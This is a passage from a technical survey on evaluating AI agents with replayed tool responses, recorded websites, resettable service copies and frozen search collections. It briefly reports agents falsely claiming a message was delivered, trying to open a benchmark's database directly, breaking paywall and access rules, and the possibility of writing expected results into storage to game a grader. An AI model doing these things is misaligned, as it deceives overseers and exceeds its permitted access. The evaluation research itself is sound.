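A replay system can combine lookup by content with lookup by occurrence, so that the k-th call with a given key gets the k-th response stored under that key. Bernstein's *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)*, the documentation of a program that coordinates agents, describes this method for model calls. If a run recorded responses A and B for one key, the replay returns A and then B, and a third request with that key is a miss.

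Either method alone has problems. Suppose an agent starts a data export and polls its status until it finishes, and the recorded responses are "running", "running" and "done". If lookup is by content and only one response is stored, the agent gets either "running" forever or "done" immediately. Lookup by occurrence returns the three responses in order.

Lookup by occurrence can return the wrong response when calls change order. Chronicle numbers the calls of each function, so the recording of the domain task would contain whois_lookup[1] for amazon.com and whois_lookup[2] for netflix.com. If a checkpoint looks up netflix.com first, it gets the amazon.com record. Unless it notices the wrong name, it will conclude that Netflix registered its domain three years before Amazon. Chawla and Koul check only that the number of calls is the same, which they acknowledge does not detect a change of order.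 Parallel lookups can cause the same error, because whichever request arrives first gets the first record.

The combination handles both cases, but it can't tell apart two identical calls made in parallel, so the harness has to number them in the order the model wrote them. It also ignores the time between calls. An agent that waits an hour before its second status check still gets "running", and one that checks four times in the first minute uses up the recording.

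Tools that change their environment expose a more serious gap. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that displays a file, edits it and displays it again. The two display commands are identical, but their correct responses differ. The combined lookup returns the correct responses if a new checkpoint runs the same commands in the same order. If the checkpoint displays the file twice before editing it, the second response shows an edit that hasn't happened yet.

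*TVCACHE* avoids this by reusing a stored response only if a previous run made exactly the same sequence of tool calls up to that point. In reinforcement learning, where many runs start from the same prompt, up to 70% of calls still matched a stored response. But if a checkpoint makes one extra lookup early on, every later call misses, unless the developer has marked the lookup tool as read-only.

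| Lookup | Repeated polling | Same calls in a different order | Parallel calls | Reading a file before and after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, one response per key | Same answer every time | Works | Works | Fails |
| Occurrence, per tool | Works for the recorded number of calls | Swaps responses | May swap responses | Works only in the recorded order |
| Content and occurrence | Works for the recorded number of calls | Works | Works unless the requests are identical | Works only in the recorded order |
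| Whole history | Works for the recorded number of calls | Misses, unless the tools are marked as changing nothing | Needs a fixed order | Works |

For tools that only read data, a key that combines content and occurrence is probably the best default. Tools that change something need either the history in the key or a restorable copy of the service.

Some debugging tools match calls even more strictly. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) replay a failed run up to a chosen point and let the agent continue live from there. Each call before that point must match the recording in both position and content, and the replay stops at the first mismatch. In their experiments on multi-agent systems, this reproduced the original failure in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% when they reran the task from the start. Matching by position makes sense here because the replayed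 part is supposed to be identical to the recording. Over a whole run, it would penalise a new checkpoint just for working in a different order.

### Blocking outside traffic

A replay should not be able to reach the live services. Otherwise, a tool that someone forgot to route through the recorder can bring drift back into the comparison or, worse, send a second real email. The recorder's rules are not enough to prevent this, because they apply only to calls the recorder intercepts. NovaFabric, for instance, reports network connections during replay but does not block them.

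The operating system can block network access during replay. Liu and Lu ran their AppWorld replays in containers with no network, and hark, a recorder for Linux, uses kernel features to cut a process off from the network and limit the system calls it can make. In a checkpoint comparison, the agent still needs to reach the model, so the evaluator has to allow the model's address and block all others. The evaluator must separately switch off any search tools that the model provider runs on its own servers, because their traffic doesn't pass through the evaluator's machine.

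Strict replay modes also need adjustment before they can be used to compare checkpoints. By default, NovaFabric ends a replay with an error if any recorded response remains unused. This makes sense for debugging, but a better checkpoint may need fewer calls and so leave some responses unused. Nakajima's strict mode compares every event with the log and stops at the first difference, which would end most comparisons of two checkpoints almost immediately.

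These modes are still useful before the comparison starts. The evaluator can replay the original run in full, including the stored model replies, to check whether it produces the same result. In ActiveGraph, code that reads the computer's clock directly passes the normal replay but fails the strict one. The error message identifies the event where the two runs diverged. Such a failure suggests that the recorder missed an input.

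### What a replay fidelity of 1.0 means

Mudasiru formally defines agrepl's key function, proves that replay is deterministic under the paper's model of an agent, and reports a replay fidelity of 1.0 over 250 replays of five workloads. The replays had no network access, and the median step took 98.3% less time than in the original runs. When comparing two runs, agrepl also separates meaningful differences in HTTP headers from noise, such as values added by the servers that deliver web content.

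The result shows that the recorder captured what those five programs needed and could find it again. But agrepl also replays the model's replies, so the agent makes the same decisions each time and sends essentially the same requests. For a program that makes one call at a time, a recorder that ignored the requests and returned the stored responses in order would also score 1.0. The score therefore doesn't rule out a key that merges amazon.com with netflix.com, or measure how many requests from a new checkpoint would find a match.

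A more relevant test would be to record one run of a checkpoint, run the same checkpoint again with the model live and the recorded responses replayed, and count the misses. Someone could then check a sample of the matches by hand.

Fidelity figures also depend on what the experimenters compare. In the AppWorld experiment, Liu and Lu counted 42 full matches among the 71 runs, and 70 matches when they compared only the verdict. Most mismatches in printed text came from the expiry times of login tokens. All 41 runs with at most one login matched fully, compared with one of the 30 runs with repeated logins.

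### Cut-point replay

Chronicle replays part of a run and executes the rest live. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay and use it to test whether a change to an agent's code fixes a recorded failure. In one of their six incidents, a user asks for a trade worth about $1,000, but the tool treats the amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The developer adds a limit to the tool. To test the fix, Chronicle returns the model's first reply, which contains the faulty order, from the recording, then runs the new version of the tool and the model's second step live.

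The test failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code in all six incidents, and harmless changes to the corrected code did not affect the result. When Chawla and Koul served everything from the recording instead, the test failed on every version, because the tool never ran and the recorder always returned the old, unsafe result.

They also made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Software testers call these altered versions mutants, and a good test should detect them. Cut-point replay caught 51. Full replay caught none because it doesn't run the changed code. Of the 141 mutants that cut-point replay missed, 110 behaved correctly on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. The other 31 changed details that the test is designed to ignore, such as a status label, and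 still blocked the unsafe action. Cut-point replay therefore seems reliable for the recorded case but provides little evidence about other inputs.

The evidence has other limits. All six agents used a simple program in place of a language model, so the experiment lacked the randomness that makes real agents hard to test. Each incident has only three steps, with no loops or retries. Chawla and Koul also wrote the failures, fixes and tests together.

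To compare checkpoints, an evaluator would instead run the model live and serve tool responses from the recording. Chronicle allows any division between live and recorded components. However, it looks up records by occurrence, which relies on the agent making the same calls in the same order, and a new checkpoint often won't. The replay would stop with an error if the number of calls changed, and could return the wrong record if only the order changed. For this use, Chronicle would also need to include request content in its lookup.

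### Secrets and versions

Recordings often contain passwords, access keys and personal data, so a recorder should remove these before writing to disk. Docker's recorder strips the headers that usually hold access keys, and Docker describes the resulting files as safe to store with the code. But stripping headers doesn't remove secrets that appear in the body of a request or in a tool's response.

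Scanning for secrets by pattern can miss real secrets and delete harmless data. The scanner in NovaFabric still misses passwords, several types of access token and most personal data. An earlier version also deleted three of the nine harmless strings that Seyedkazemi Ardebili planted in the test data, because those three had the same length as a secret. Such deletions can break a task during replay. If the scanner removes an order number from a response, no checkpoint can use that number in its next call. Replacing each secret with a fixed placeholder of the same format is safer, because the placeholder stays consistent throughout the run.

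Redaction also affects the key. If the recorder computes the key from the original request but stores the redacted version, nobody can rebuild the key from the file. dream_http_client, an HTTP library, therefore recommends cleaning the request before computing the key, as in the pseudocode above.

Each recording needs a version, and so do the rules for matching requests to it. When Bernstein's developers added settings such as the temperature to the key, every older recording stopped matching, and users had to record again. *TomasuLLM* stores a version number with its matching rules, so that a change in the rules causes a miss rather than a silent mismatch. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents (2026)* gives every reported run a record that includes the versions of the tasks, environment, grader and replay program. *Replayable Financial Agents (2026)* says evaluators should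 also note the sampling settings that the harness sent to the provider, which may differ from the ones they requested.

Docker advises developers to delete and re-record a cassette when the agent's instructions change significantly. That works for software tests, where only the latest version has to pass. In a comparison, a new recording changes the test, so the old checkpoint has to run on it too. Node.js has an update mode that can play back stored responses and record new ones, which is convenient for maintaining a recording but risky during an evaluation. If checkpoint A runs first and makes requests that have no stored response, checkpoint B will run on a larger recording, with responses from two dates. The evaluator should therefore make the recording read-only before the first checkpoint runs and publish its hash with the scores.

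## Recording and replaying websites

A web page is harder to record than an API call because opening it sets off many requests, most of which the agent never chose. *TRACE* (2025) describes a tool that turns one person's browsing session into an offline test environment. The paper's six recordings, from sites such as GitHub, Amazon and Airbnb, each involved hundreds to thousands of HTTP requests.

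A browser first fetches an HTML document and turns it into a tree of page elements called the Document Object Model (DOM). It then fetches the images, style sheets and scripts that the document refers to. The scripts can change the tree and request more content, some immediately and some only when the user scrolls, types or points at a menu. Large-scale archive crawlers miss much of the content loaded this way, according to *Adapting the Hypercube Model to Archive Deferred Representations and Their Descendants* (2016). When someone later opens the archived page, its scripts request the missing content and either get an error or reach the live web, which puts current content in an old page. Recordings for agents can fail in the same way. If the recorded session never scrolled to the bottom of a hotel list, an agent that scrolls there during replay will find hotels missing, or will see current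 prices if the network is still open.

Scripts also build addresses as they run. Suppose a hotel site adds two cache-busting values, the time and a random number, to every request for prices:

```
Recorded   GET /prices?city=lisbon&night=2026-03-13&t=1773136931&r=0.8127
Replayed   GET /prices?city=lisbon&night=2026-03-13&t=1780671044&r=0.2290
```

Both requests are for the same prices, but an exact lookup will not match them. The changing value can be in any part of the address. *Paper Summary* (2025), a post by researchers who archive online advertisements, describes an ad that failed to load on replay because a script had put a random value in the subdomain, the part of the address before the site's name.

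### What to store

The simplest record of a page is a screenshot, which is enough for grading. The grader in *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search the web, checks details in an agent's answer against screenshots of the cited pages. An evaluator can also show an agent a recorded screenshot and ask where it would click next. But if the agent chooses a different link from the one in the recording, the evaluator has no next page to show it.

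A saved copy of the DOM also contains text below the visible part of the page and the names of buttons and fields. The agent can search this text and pick out an element precisely. Without working scripts, however, the copy records only the end state of one page load. *Jawa*, a 2022 design for web archives, starts from the observation that storing only this state breaks any interaction that a script would have handled later, such as opening a menu or filtering a list.

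To keep these interactions, a recorder has to store all the HTTP traffic and let a browser run the page again. The two common file formats for this are HAR (HTTP Archive) and WARC (Web Archive). Both hold the headers and bodies of requests and responses, with details such as timestamps. *Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes their differences as minor. For example, WARC removes duplicate requests and HAR does not.

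| Stored | What the agent can do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Read what was visible and propose one next action | The result of any action that the recorded session did not take |
| DOM | Also read off-screen text and select elements by name | Menus, filters and anything else that needs a script |
| All HTTP traffic (HAR or WARC) | Also scroll, type, open menus and follow links, if the recorded session fetched the necessary data | Data that the session never fetched |

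Neither HAR nor WARC stores what happened inside the browser, such as the random numbers the scripts generated. Hantke and colleagues modified the Chromium browser to record a detailed timeline of what each page executed, in a new format called .web. This lets researchers study a past visit without running the page again. An agent needs the page to run, though, because it may click something nobody clicked during the recording.

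### Serving the recorded traffic

Chromium's *Web Page Replay*, a tool for measuring how fast Chrome loads pages, illustrates the basic mechanism. The user starts a small server on the test machine and launches the browser with a rule that sends all website requests to that server. In record mode, the server fetches the real responses and saves them in an archive. In replay mode, it answers from the archive. The agent still sees the original addresses in the address bar. The browser has to accept the server's own certificate, as with other proxies that read encrypted traffic. A companion program lists, adds, merges and removes archive entries, so the user can delete a stray error page before a comparison begins.

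Stored responses arrive faster than live ones, which can change what an agent sees. If the harness takes a screenshot one second after each click, a live page may still be half empty while the replayed page is complete. *WebPageReplay*, the guide to a speed-testing program built on Chromium's tool, describes how the program adds a chosen delay to the local server. Evaluators could do the same, or have the harness wait until the page finishes loading.

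Public web archives rewrite the pages they serve because they can't ask every visitor to redirect their browser. They change the addresses in each page to point to the archive and insert code that intercepts the addresses that scripts build later. These edits cause errors. Zhu, Sun and Madhyastha (2026), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Errors in Serving Archived Web Pages*, estimate that about 13% of archived pages lack some content or have lost functions that ought to work, even when the archive has captured everything and dealt with randomness and user interactions. On one university's site, for instance, the menu no longer opened. Fixing a handful of bugs in pywb, the most widely used program for serving archived pages, reduced the share of pages on which their tool reported a problem from 15% to 9%.

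This is the best available measurement of replay fidelity for websites, but it doesn't transfer directly to agent tests. Evaluators control the browser, so they can avoid this kind of error by redirecting its traffic and serving the original files unedited. They still have to deal with missing interactions and changing addresses, which the estimate assumes don't occur.

Comparing screenshots is a poor way to check a recording. In the same study, it flagged 69% of archived pages, often only because an animation or a rotating banner was at a different point. Zhu and colleagues instead compare which script operations shaped the page during recording and during replay. Counting errors is also misleading, because 56% of the errors in their sample did not affect anything a user would notice. Many came from scripts that collect visitor statistics. An evaluator who sees many missed requests on a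 page should therefore find out what they were for before rejecting the recording.

### Fixing clocks and random numbers

One way to deal with changing addresses is to make the page compute the same address every time. Scripts get the time and random numbers from functions built into the browser, and a replay tool can replace those functions before the page's own scripts run. The code of an older version of Web Page Replay, published by Chromium, shows how this works. The tool inserts a short script that redefines three functions:

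- Math.random normally returns an unpredictable number between 0 and 1. The replacement returns 0.462 for the first 25 calls, 0.562 for the next 25 and so on, and subtracts 1 whenever the total passes 1.
- crypto.getRandomValues, which supplies random numbers for security purposes, now takes them from the new Math.random.
- Date, which gives the current time, starts at a fixed time, usually that of the recording, and moves forward by 50 milliseconds after every 25 calls.

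If this script runs during both recording and replay, the hotel page would put the same t and r into its price request in both, as long as it calls the functions the same number of times. Small differences in the number of calls usually don't matter, because the functions return the same value for each block of 25 calls. The developers of an Apache project that reuses the script describe the resulting pages as "more or less deterministic when loaded repeatedly".

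This is less reliable with agents, because every scroll or click can run scripts that call these functions. A checkpoint that scrolls through the list before searching may therefore send a different r from one that searches immediately. Fixed values can also disrupt a page. A script that draws two random identifiers in a row will usually get the same one twice, and one that checks the clock until ten seconds have passed will need 5,000 calls, since the replacement clock ignores real time.

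Goel, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found in *Addressing the Adverse Impacts of JavaScript on Web Archives* that removing all such variation can break pages, and they recommended removing it selectively. A page may fetch different files depending on the browser, operating system, screen size, location or internet connection type. Their archive stores these characteristics during recording and returns the same values during replay. It leaves other sources of variation alone if they don't affect which files the page fetches. They tested this on 3,000 pages from 300 sites. Before the change, one page in ten had more than 30% of its requests fail. Afterwards, 95% of pages had no failed requests.

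Evaluators can take the simple precaution of using the same browser version, window size and language settings for the recording and every replay. The version matters because browser behavior changes between versions. Hantke and colleagues point out that Chromium loaded insecure scripts on secure pages before 2015 but has blocked them since. A page that relied on such a script would have worked when it was recorded before the change, but the same recording would break in a newer browser. The page's clock should also match the date in the agent's prompt.

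### World of Bits

Researchers have used recorded websites to train and test agents since at least *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017). They wanted agents to perform tasks on real websites with a keyboard and mouse, but the sites kept changing, so they stored the HTTP traffic while people demonstrated the tasks. On four flight-booking sites, a proxy between the browser and the web recorded the demonstrations and later replayed the responses to agents, with a rule for requests that no demonstrator had made. For other tasks, crowdworkers wrote questions and then showed how to find the answers on real sites.

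Shi and colleagues accurately call the result a "reproducible offline approximation" of a website. The agent could act on the page, not just view it, but the recording contained only what the site had sent during the demonstrations. Human demonstrators can record tasks that no current agent can solve, an advantage that later automated systems lack.

### Weblica

Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *WEBLICA*, automated the process at Apple to produce training environments for agents that work from screenshots. Their collection of recorded sites is called Weblica-Cache. The main difficulty was that each site has its own changing parameters, and writing rules for thousands of sites by hand would take too long. The pipeline works as follows:

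1. An agent based on the model Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct attempts a task on the live site. The recorder saves all the traffic and every request parameter, without filtering anything.
2. The system plays the session back from the recording and lists the requests that find no match.
3. It compares each missed request with similar ones in the recording to see which parameters changed. For the hotel site, it would find that t and r differ while the city and the night are the same.
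4. From these reports, it generates rules for the site that remove the changing parameters from addresses, headers and request bodies. It also writes artificial responses for requests that don't matter to the task, such as visitor statistics.
5. It plays the session back again with the network completely cut off, to check that the rules work.
6. It keeps the session only if the agent completes the task under these conditions.

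The tasks came from a collection that covers 146,000 websites, and the pipeline produced 15,600 environments.

Step 3 assumes that a parameter which changes between visits carries no meaning. This is usually true of session tokens but not always of dates. Suppose the hotel site fills in tonight's date by default. If the playback happens a day after the recording, the night parameter will differ too, and the system may ignore it. An agent that asks for prices in April would then get those for 13 March. Step 6 would probably not reveal the mistake, because the recording agent's own task would still work. Fixing the page's clock before the comparison would prevent this error. Having a person review the rules for parameters whose names suggest a date, place or quantity would also help.

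Training on only the recorded sites raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 28.6% to 35.3% on the live benchmark Online-Mind2Web, and from 24.1% to 35.8% on DeepShop, a shopping benchmark. Recorded pages therefore seem close enough to real ones for agents to learn from. Training on websites written by a coding agent did better on most benchmarks, reaching 39.2% on Online-Mind2Web but only 34.2% on DeepShop. Kar and colleagues tested their models on live and generated sites, so the experiment doesn't show that scores on recorded pages would rank two checkpoints correctly.

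### What the success filter removes

Keeping only the sessions in which an agent succeeded makes sense for training, because an agent learns little from a task that can't be completed in the recording. If the same collection were used as a test, this filter would distort the results in several ways.

Kar and colleagues' method excludes websites that are hard to record, such as those with bot detection or unusually changeable pages. They acknowledge that it works only for sites where they can obtain stable recordings. If a checkpoint got better at handling difficult sites, the results would probably not reflect it.

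The filter also removes tasks that the recording agent failed, which makes the test easier and can shrink or exaggerate real differences. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and the recording agent solves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. If one success is enough to keep a task, about 450 easy tasks and 150 hard ones remain, and the same agent would average 75% on these. If a new checkpoint solves the hard tasks 40% of the time and the easy ones as often as before, it leads by 5 points on all 1,000 tasks but by only 2.5 on the 600 that remain. If it had improved by 10 points on the easy tasks instead, the filter would increase its lead from 5 points to 7.5.

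What remains also favours agents that behave like the one that made the recording, as in Kamiński and colleagues' benchmark. This bias can make further training look less effective than it was.

An evaluator can reduce these effects by testing whether the recording works separately from whether the agent can solve the task, instead of combining the two in one filter. To test the recording, the evaluator can repeat the recorded actions offline and check that the same pages appear, even if the agent failed the task. For tasks that no agent has solved, a person can demonstrate a solution, as in *World of Bits* and *TRACE*. All six *TRACE* recordings took less than 40 minutes in total, so this is practical for a test of a few hundred tasks. Evaluators should always report how many tasks they dropped at each step.

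### Recorded access barriers

In *AgentHeal*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use recorded error pages, which are usually a nuisance, to study what agents do when the page a user asked for is unavailable. They collected 180 real barriers on 121 hosts, 20 in each of nine categories, including dead links, paywalls, login pages, human-verification checks and rate limits. They captured each target page once, in October 2026, and found a legitimate alternative where one existed, such as a free preprint of a paywalled article. During the test, the agent receives the recorded responses at their original addresses. The replay also includes a simulated web archive and each site's robots.txt file, which lists pages that automated visitors should avoid.

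Replay suits this purpose well. Live barriers come and go, so one agent might meet a verification check that the next one doesn't. Many recorded barriers also need little data. A dead link, for example, returns the same error whatever the agent does. If an agent tries to get around a paywall, the attempt appears in the evaluator's log without reaching a real publisher.

The 13 models completed between 43.0% and 86.2% of the tasks, with an average of 63.4%. They broke an access rule in an average of 17.7% of these episodes, compared with 11.0% in an artificial web that the researchers built for the same study. The researchers attribute the higher rate to the recorded barriers being authentic, although the two sets also contain different tasks.

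A real rate limit expires, so an agent that waits as instructed will get the page. In *AgentHeal*, the limit is frozen for the whole episode, so waiting never helps and only an alternative source counts. Agents also can't open legitimate copies that the researchers didn't find and record. The researchers note that the replay doesn't capture changes in search rankings or in the contents of archives.

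### Why not use the Wayback Machine?

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine holds dated copies of a huge number of pages, making it a possible alternative to recording websites. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) considered using it for a benchmark on how agents cope with changes in web design, but they rebuilt the websites themselves because an agent using the archive gets an error if it moves to a state that hasn't been saved. The archive also limits the rate of requests, which rules out running many agents at once without permission.

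An archive may also show a page in a form that never existed. It saves a page and its parts separately, and *Caching HTTP 404 Responses Eliminates Unnecessary Archival Replay Requests* (2022) warns that their dates may not match. A hotel page from March could appear with a price list from May. The rewriting errors that Zhu and colleagues measured apply fully here. The agent can also tell that it isn't on the live site because the address bar shows the archive's address with a date in it.

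The archive is still useful for checking what a page said on a given date, for instance to verify an old reference answer. A dedicated recording, in which one session fetches all the parts of a page within a few minutes, is better for comparing agents.

### Logins, searches and purchases

A recording contains the responses a website's servers sent but not the programs and databases that produced them. This matters most for logins, searches and purchases.

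Zhu and colleagues list logins among the functions that do not work on archived pages, along with live chat and human-verification checks. *TRACE* does replay recorded sign-ins to GitHub and Amazon, but no server checks the password. The browser normally sends the password in the body of the request, so any password will work if the matching rules ignore the body. If the rules include the body, the agent must enter exactly what the recorder stored. *TRACE* keeps login details separate so that users can replace them with dummy values before sharing a recording, and the rules must then ignore the password. Such a test can show that an agent found and filled in the login form, but an agent that mistyped the password would also pass.

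Search boxes can also fail, because most large sites search on the server and the recording holds results only for the queries that someone typed. Some sites instead send the whole list of products to the browser and filter it there, so any search works offline. Even a recorded query can produce different requests during replay if the site offers suggestions as the user types. A person who types "Lisbon" may trigger a request for each letter, while an agent that enters the whole word at once triggers only one. When *TRACE* finds no exact match for an address, it looks for one with similar characters and, if several remain plausible, uses a language model to choose. This helps with changing timestamps, but it could also match a search for hotels in London with stored results for Lisbon.

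When an agent makes a purchase, the site's responses depend on what the agent did earlier. If the recorded session put one lacrosse ball in the cart, the stored cart page will show one ball, even if a later agent adds two. Kar and colleagues turned to generated websites partly because caching captures such tasks poorly. The evaluator can still inspect the final request to check whether the agent tried to order the right item and quantity and send them to the right address. But the replay doesn't create an order, so an agent that opens its order history to confirm the purchase will see either an error or the order from the recording. As a result, an agent that checks its work may do worse than one that never does.

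## Resettable copies of services and fixed search collections

Restoring a state snapshot instead of replaying responses solves the shopping-cart problem, because the shop's own program tracks what the agent adds and buys. But outsiders can't copy the software behind Amazon or Gmail, so they have to write an imitation or install a similar open-source program.

### The reset cycle

Testing an agent on a resettable copy takes five steps:

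1. The evaluator builds the copy by installing the program and filling its database with invented users, products or messages.
2. The evaluator takes a snapshot of the database and of any files the program uses.
3. Before each run, the harness restores the snapshot, starts the program and logs in as the agent's user.
4. The agent works on the task until it declares itself finished or reaches a step limit.
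5. A checking program compares the final database with the starting one and looks for the changes that the task required.

Skipping the restore makes the results depend on what happened in earlier tasks. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebArena-Pro* that WebArena, a widely used benchmark of self-hosted websites, carries changes over from one task to the next. If checkpoint A deletes a customer by mistake in task 3, it may face a harder task 50 than checkpoint B does. WebArena-Pro starts every task in a fresh container, a packaged copy of a program that runs separately from everything else on the machine. Tasks can then also run in parallel without affecting each other.

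Since the final check looks only at the result, a checkpoint that reaches it by a new route can get full credit. The check also catches false reports. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on copies of five office services. When two of the models couldn't find a Slack channel, they posted the message to Slackbot, Slack's automated helper, and reported that it had reached the intended person. The database showed that it had gone to Slackbot.

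But a checking program finds only what its writer thought to look for. When a criterion allows more than one acceptable result, Kerboua and colleagues take solutions that fail the database check and test them with pattern-matching rules, then with a language model, which can recognise a correct but unexpected solution. This reintroduces some of the variation between gradings that a database check avoids.

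Besides restoring the database, the evaluator has to fix the clock, the random seed and the software versions, and block outside connections, as for a recorded website. In one *WebArena-Pro* task, the agent has to find the fastest flight on 15 June 2026. A flight search that uses the computer's real clock might reject that date from 16 June onwards.

The agent must not be able to reach the database directly. In *CLAWSBENCH*, some agents searched the system settings for the services' addresses and then tried to open the database file with a short Python program. File permissions stopped them, and no agent gained direct access in any of the 7,224 runs.

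### How close the copies are

Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, built imitations of 11 popular websites, including Omnizon for Amazon and Udriver for Uber, and wrote 112 tasks for them. In one task, the agent has to rebook the last place where the user stayed in London and remind the landlord of the earlier visit. Prices, messages, dates and time zones never change. Each site keeps the agent's changes in the browser's local storage, so visiting the site's /clear address resets it. At /config, the evaluator can set the conditions of the run, for example by slowing a site down or making Udriver fail to find a driver.

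In April 2025 the best model completed 41.07% of the tasks. In a typical failure, an agent that had to buy two items clicked the wrong button for the second and checked out even though the cart showed only one.

*REAL*'s developers host the sites on public servers, so evaluators need no setup but rely on the developers to keep the version unchanged. The sites' state is stored in the agent's own browser, where some agents may run arbitrary JavaScript, so an agent could in principle write the expected result into storage without doing the task. Garg and colleagues also removed logins and bot detection, and they warn against treating a result on the copies as equivalent to a result on the real sites.

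The most careful check of fidelity comes from *CLAWSBENCH*, which imitates Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack. Li and colleagues sent requests to real accounts and stored 169 pairs of requests and responses. They then compared the copies' responses with the real ones and wrote 328 automated tests to keep the two in line. The comparison covered the names of the fields, the types of their values, the form of empty lists and the side effects of each change. It turned up 11 kinds of bug that recurred across the services, all of which the researchers fixed before testing any agents. For example:

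- After an edit, the copy returned the whole object, while the real service returned only a few fields.
- The copy gave an empty field the value null, while the real service left the field out.
- The copy lacked items that every real account contains from the start.
- The copy stored a fixed value where the real service calculates one at the time of the request.
- The copy changed the wrong things after an action, because its developers had guessed the service's rules.

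A developer who worked only from the documentation could easily have made any of these mistakes, so comparing with real responses seems worth the effort. But the tests compare only the structure of responses, so a copy whose search returned different emails from Gmail's might pass. The copies cover all 38 of Calendar's methods but only 45 of Slack's 83, and they have no rate limits, delays or other users working at the same time.

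The copies displayed a warning that authentication was disabled, a small difference from the real services that clearly affected scores. GPT-5.4 stopped because of the warning in 39 runs in a harness called OpenClaw, but carried on as normal in OpenAI's Codex harness. A comparison of the two harnesses would therefore partly measure how they react to a message that no real user would see. Reading a sample of failed runs is probably the best way to find such problems. It is less clear whether the finer details of the copies matter, since Li and colleagues did not test whether simpler copies would have given different scores.

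*WebArena-Pro* has the widest range, with 20 programs and 300 tasks, 96 of which involve more than one program. It includes real open-source products such as Nextcloud and Mattermost, which stand in for Google Drive and Slack. An agent therefore works with complete software, but not the software most people use, and Kerboua and colleagues claim only that the working patterns are similar. A person tried each task on the running program to confirm that it was feasible.

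Before that, the researchers ran a language-model agent on every proposed task and discarded those it solved on its first attempt. Unlike the success filter in Weblica-Cache, this filter disadvantages agents similar to the screening agent, because it removes tasks they find easy.

In the November 2026 results, GPT 6.1 Sol in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code both completed 62.3% of the tasks. Scores can depend heavily on the harness, as Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 48.0% in the coding harness OpenCode and 30.3% in a simpler one that gave it audio and video directly. An earlier conference abstract for *WebArena-Pro* lists the same model at 37.0%, also on 300 tasks with a limit of 50 steps. Scores from two publications aren't comparable just because the environment is resettable, so researchers have to rerun the old checkpoint in the same setup as the new one.

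Running the tests is fairly cheap. For all 300 tasks, the model calls cost $166 for GPT 6.1 Sol in Codex and $386 for Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, and the language-model grader added less than $4. These figures exclude hosting, which can take a lot of storage. Ishmam and Marino note that the copy of Wikipedia in the original WebArena needs 89 GB. Most of the expense comes from building and maintaining the copies. Li and colleagues had to implement 189 API methods for just five services, and whenever one of those services changes, someone has to collect new responses and correct the copy.

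### A fixed collection for web search

Web search needs a different solution because an evaluator can't put a commercial search engine, or the vast number of pages it searches, in a container. The evaluator can instead freeze a collection of documents and search it with a local program called a retriever. Every query then gets a response, and the same query will get the same response a year later if the retriever and its index haven't changed.

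In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find online. They gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3 model, which searched the live web for pages that supported each clue in the question. They dropped 124 questions because the model produced no usable evidence, and another 137 because they couldn't download all the pages.

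Fourteen students then checked the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passage that proved each clue, and if a passage was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. This took more than 400 hours and left 830 questions. To make the right pages harder to find, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and collected up to 100 Google results for each simpler question. The final collection has 100,195 documents.

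The collection contains the answers. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question, it answered 93.49% correctly, and human checkers confirmed that the documents were sufficient for the rest. In the one case tested, the agent also needed the collection. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter research model answered only 4.58% of the questions without a search tool.

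An agent's accuracy depends heavily on the retriever. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, which matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that matches meanings. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with the neural retriever, and it needed slightly fewer searches with the neural retriever.

The choice of retriever can reverse a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-4.1 by 19.0% to 14.6% with BM25, but lost by 28.7% to 35.4% with the neural retriever. Both comparisons are repeatable, but neither shows which model would do better with Google. It seems sensible to test checkpoints with at least two retrievers and to be suspicious of any lead that appears with only one.

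The fixed collection may also make models trained similarly to o3 look better than they would on the live web. Because o3 found most of the evidence, the collection contains the pages that o3 would use to prove each clue. An agent that would prove the same fact from a different page may find that page missing. The 124 questions for which o3 produced nothing were also dropped. An evaluator could check for this bias by using another company's model to collect the evidence again for a few hundred questions and seeing whether the ranking changes.

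The collection's small size is another concern, because a real search engine can return far more wrong pages. Chen and colleagues added a general web collection, bringing the total to 9.77 million documents. This is nearly 100 times the original size, although they describe it as ten times. With the neural retriever, one model's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% and another's from 10.4% to 8.3%. With BM25, both improved slightly. The researchers conclude that the smaller collection is adequate for comparisons. The results are weak evidence about strong agents, because both models answered only about a tenth of the questions correctly even with the smaller collection.

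Vuong and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses that all searched the same *BrowseComp-Plus* index. GPT-5.4 answered 84.7% of the questions in the weakest harness and 94.9% in the team's own harness, which returns short snippets instead of long passages. The best setup misses about 42 of the 830 questions, which leaves little room to distinguish between two strong checkpoints.

They also tested 57 of the questions on an independent collection of 553 million documents. GPT-5.4's score dropped to 68.4%, although these questions may be harder or easier than the full set. In their harness, Qwen3.8-27B beat a specialised research model by 87.1% to 80.1% on the small collection but lost to it by 35.1% to 45.6% on the large one. The gap on the large collection is only six questions and could be chance. In one of the other harnesses, the same model scored higher on both collections.

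### Do the scores carry over to live services?

The most direct test would be to run several checkpoints on both a copy and the live original on the same day and compare the rankings. None of the benchmarks above includes such a test. The available evidence, which is less direct, shows how scores change when researchers add one feature of the live web, such as a network fault or a redesigned page, to a controlled test.

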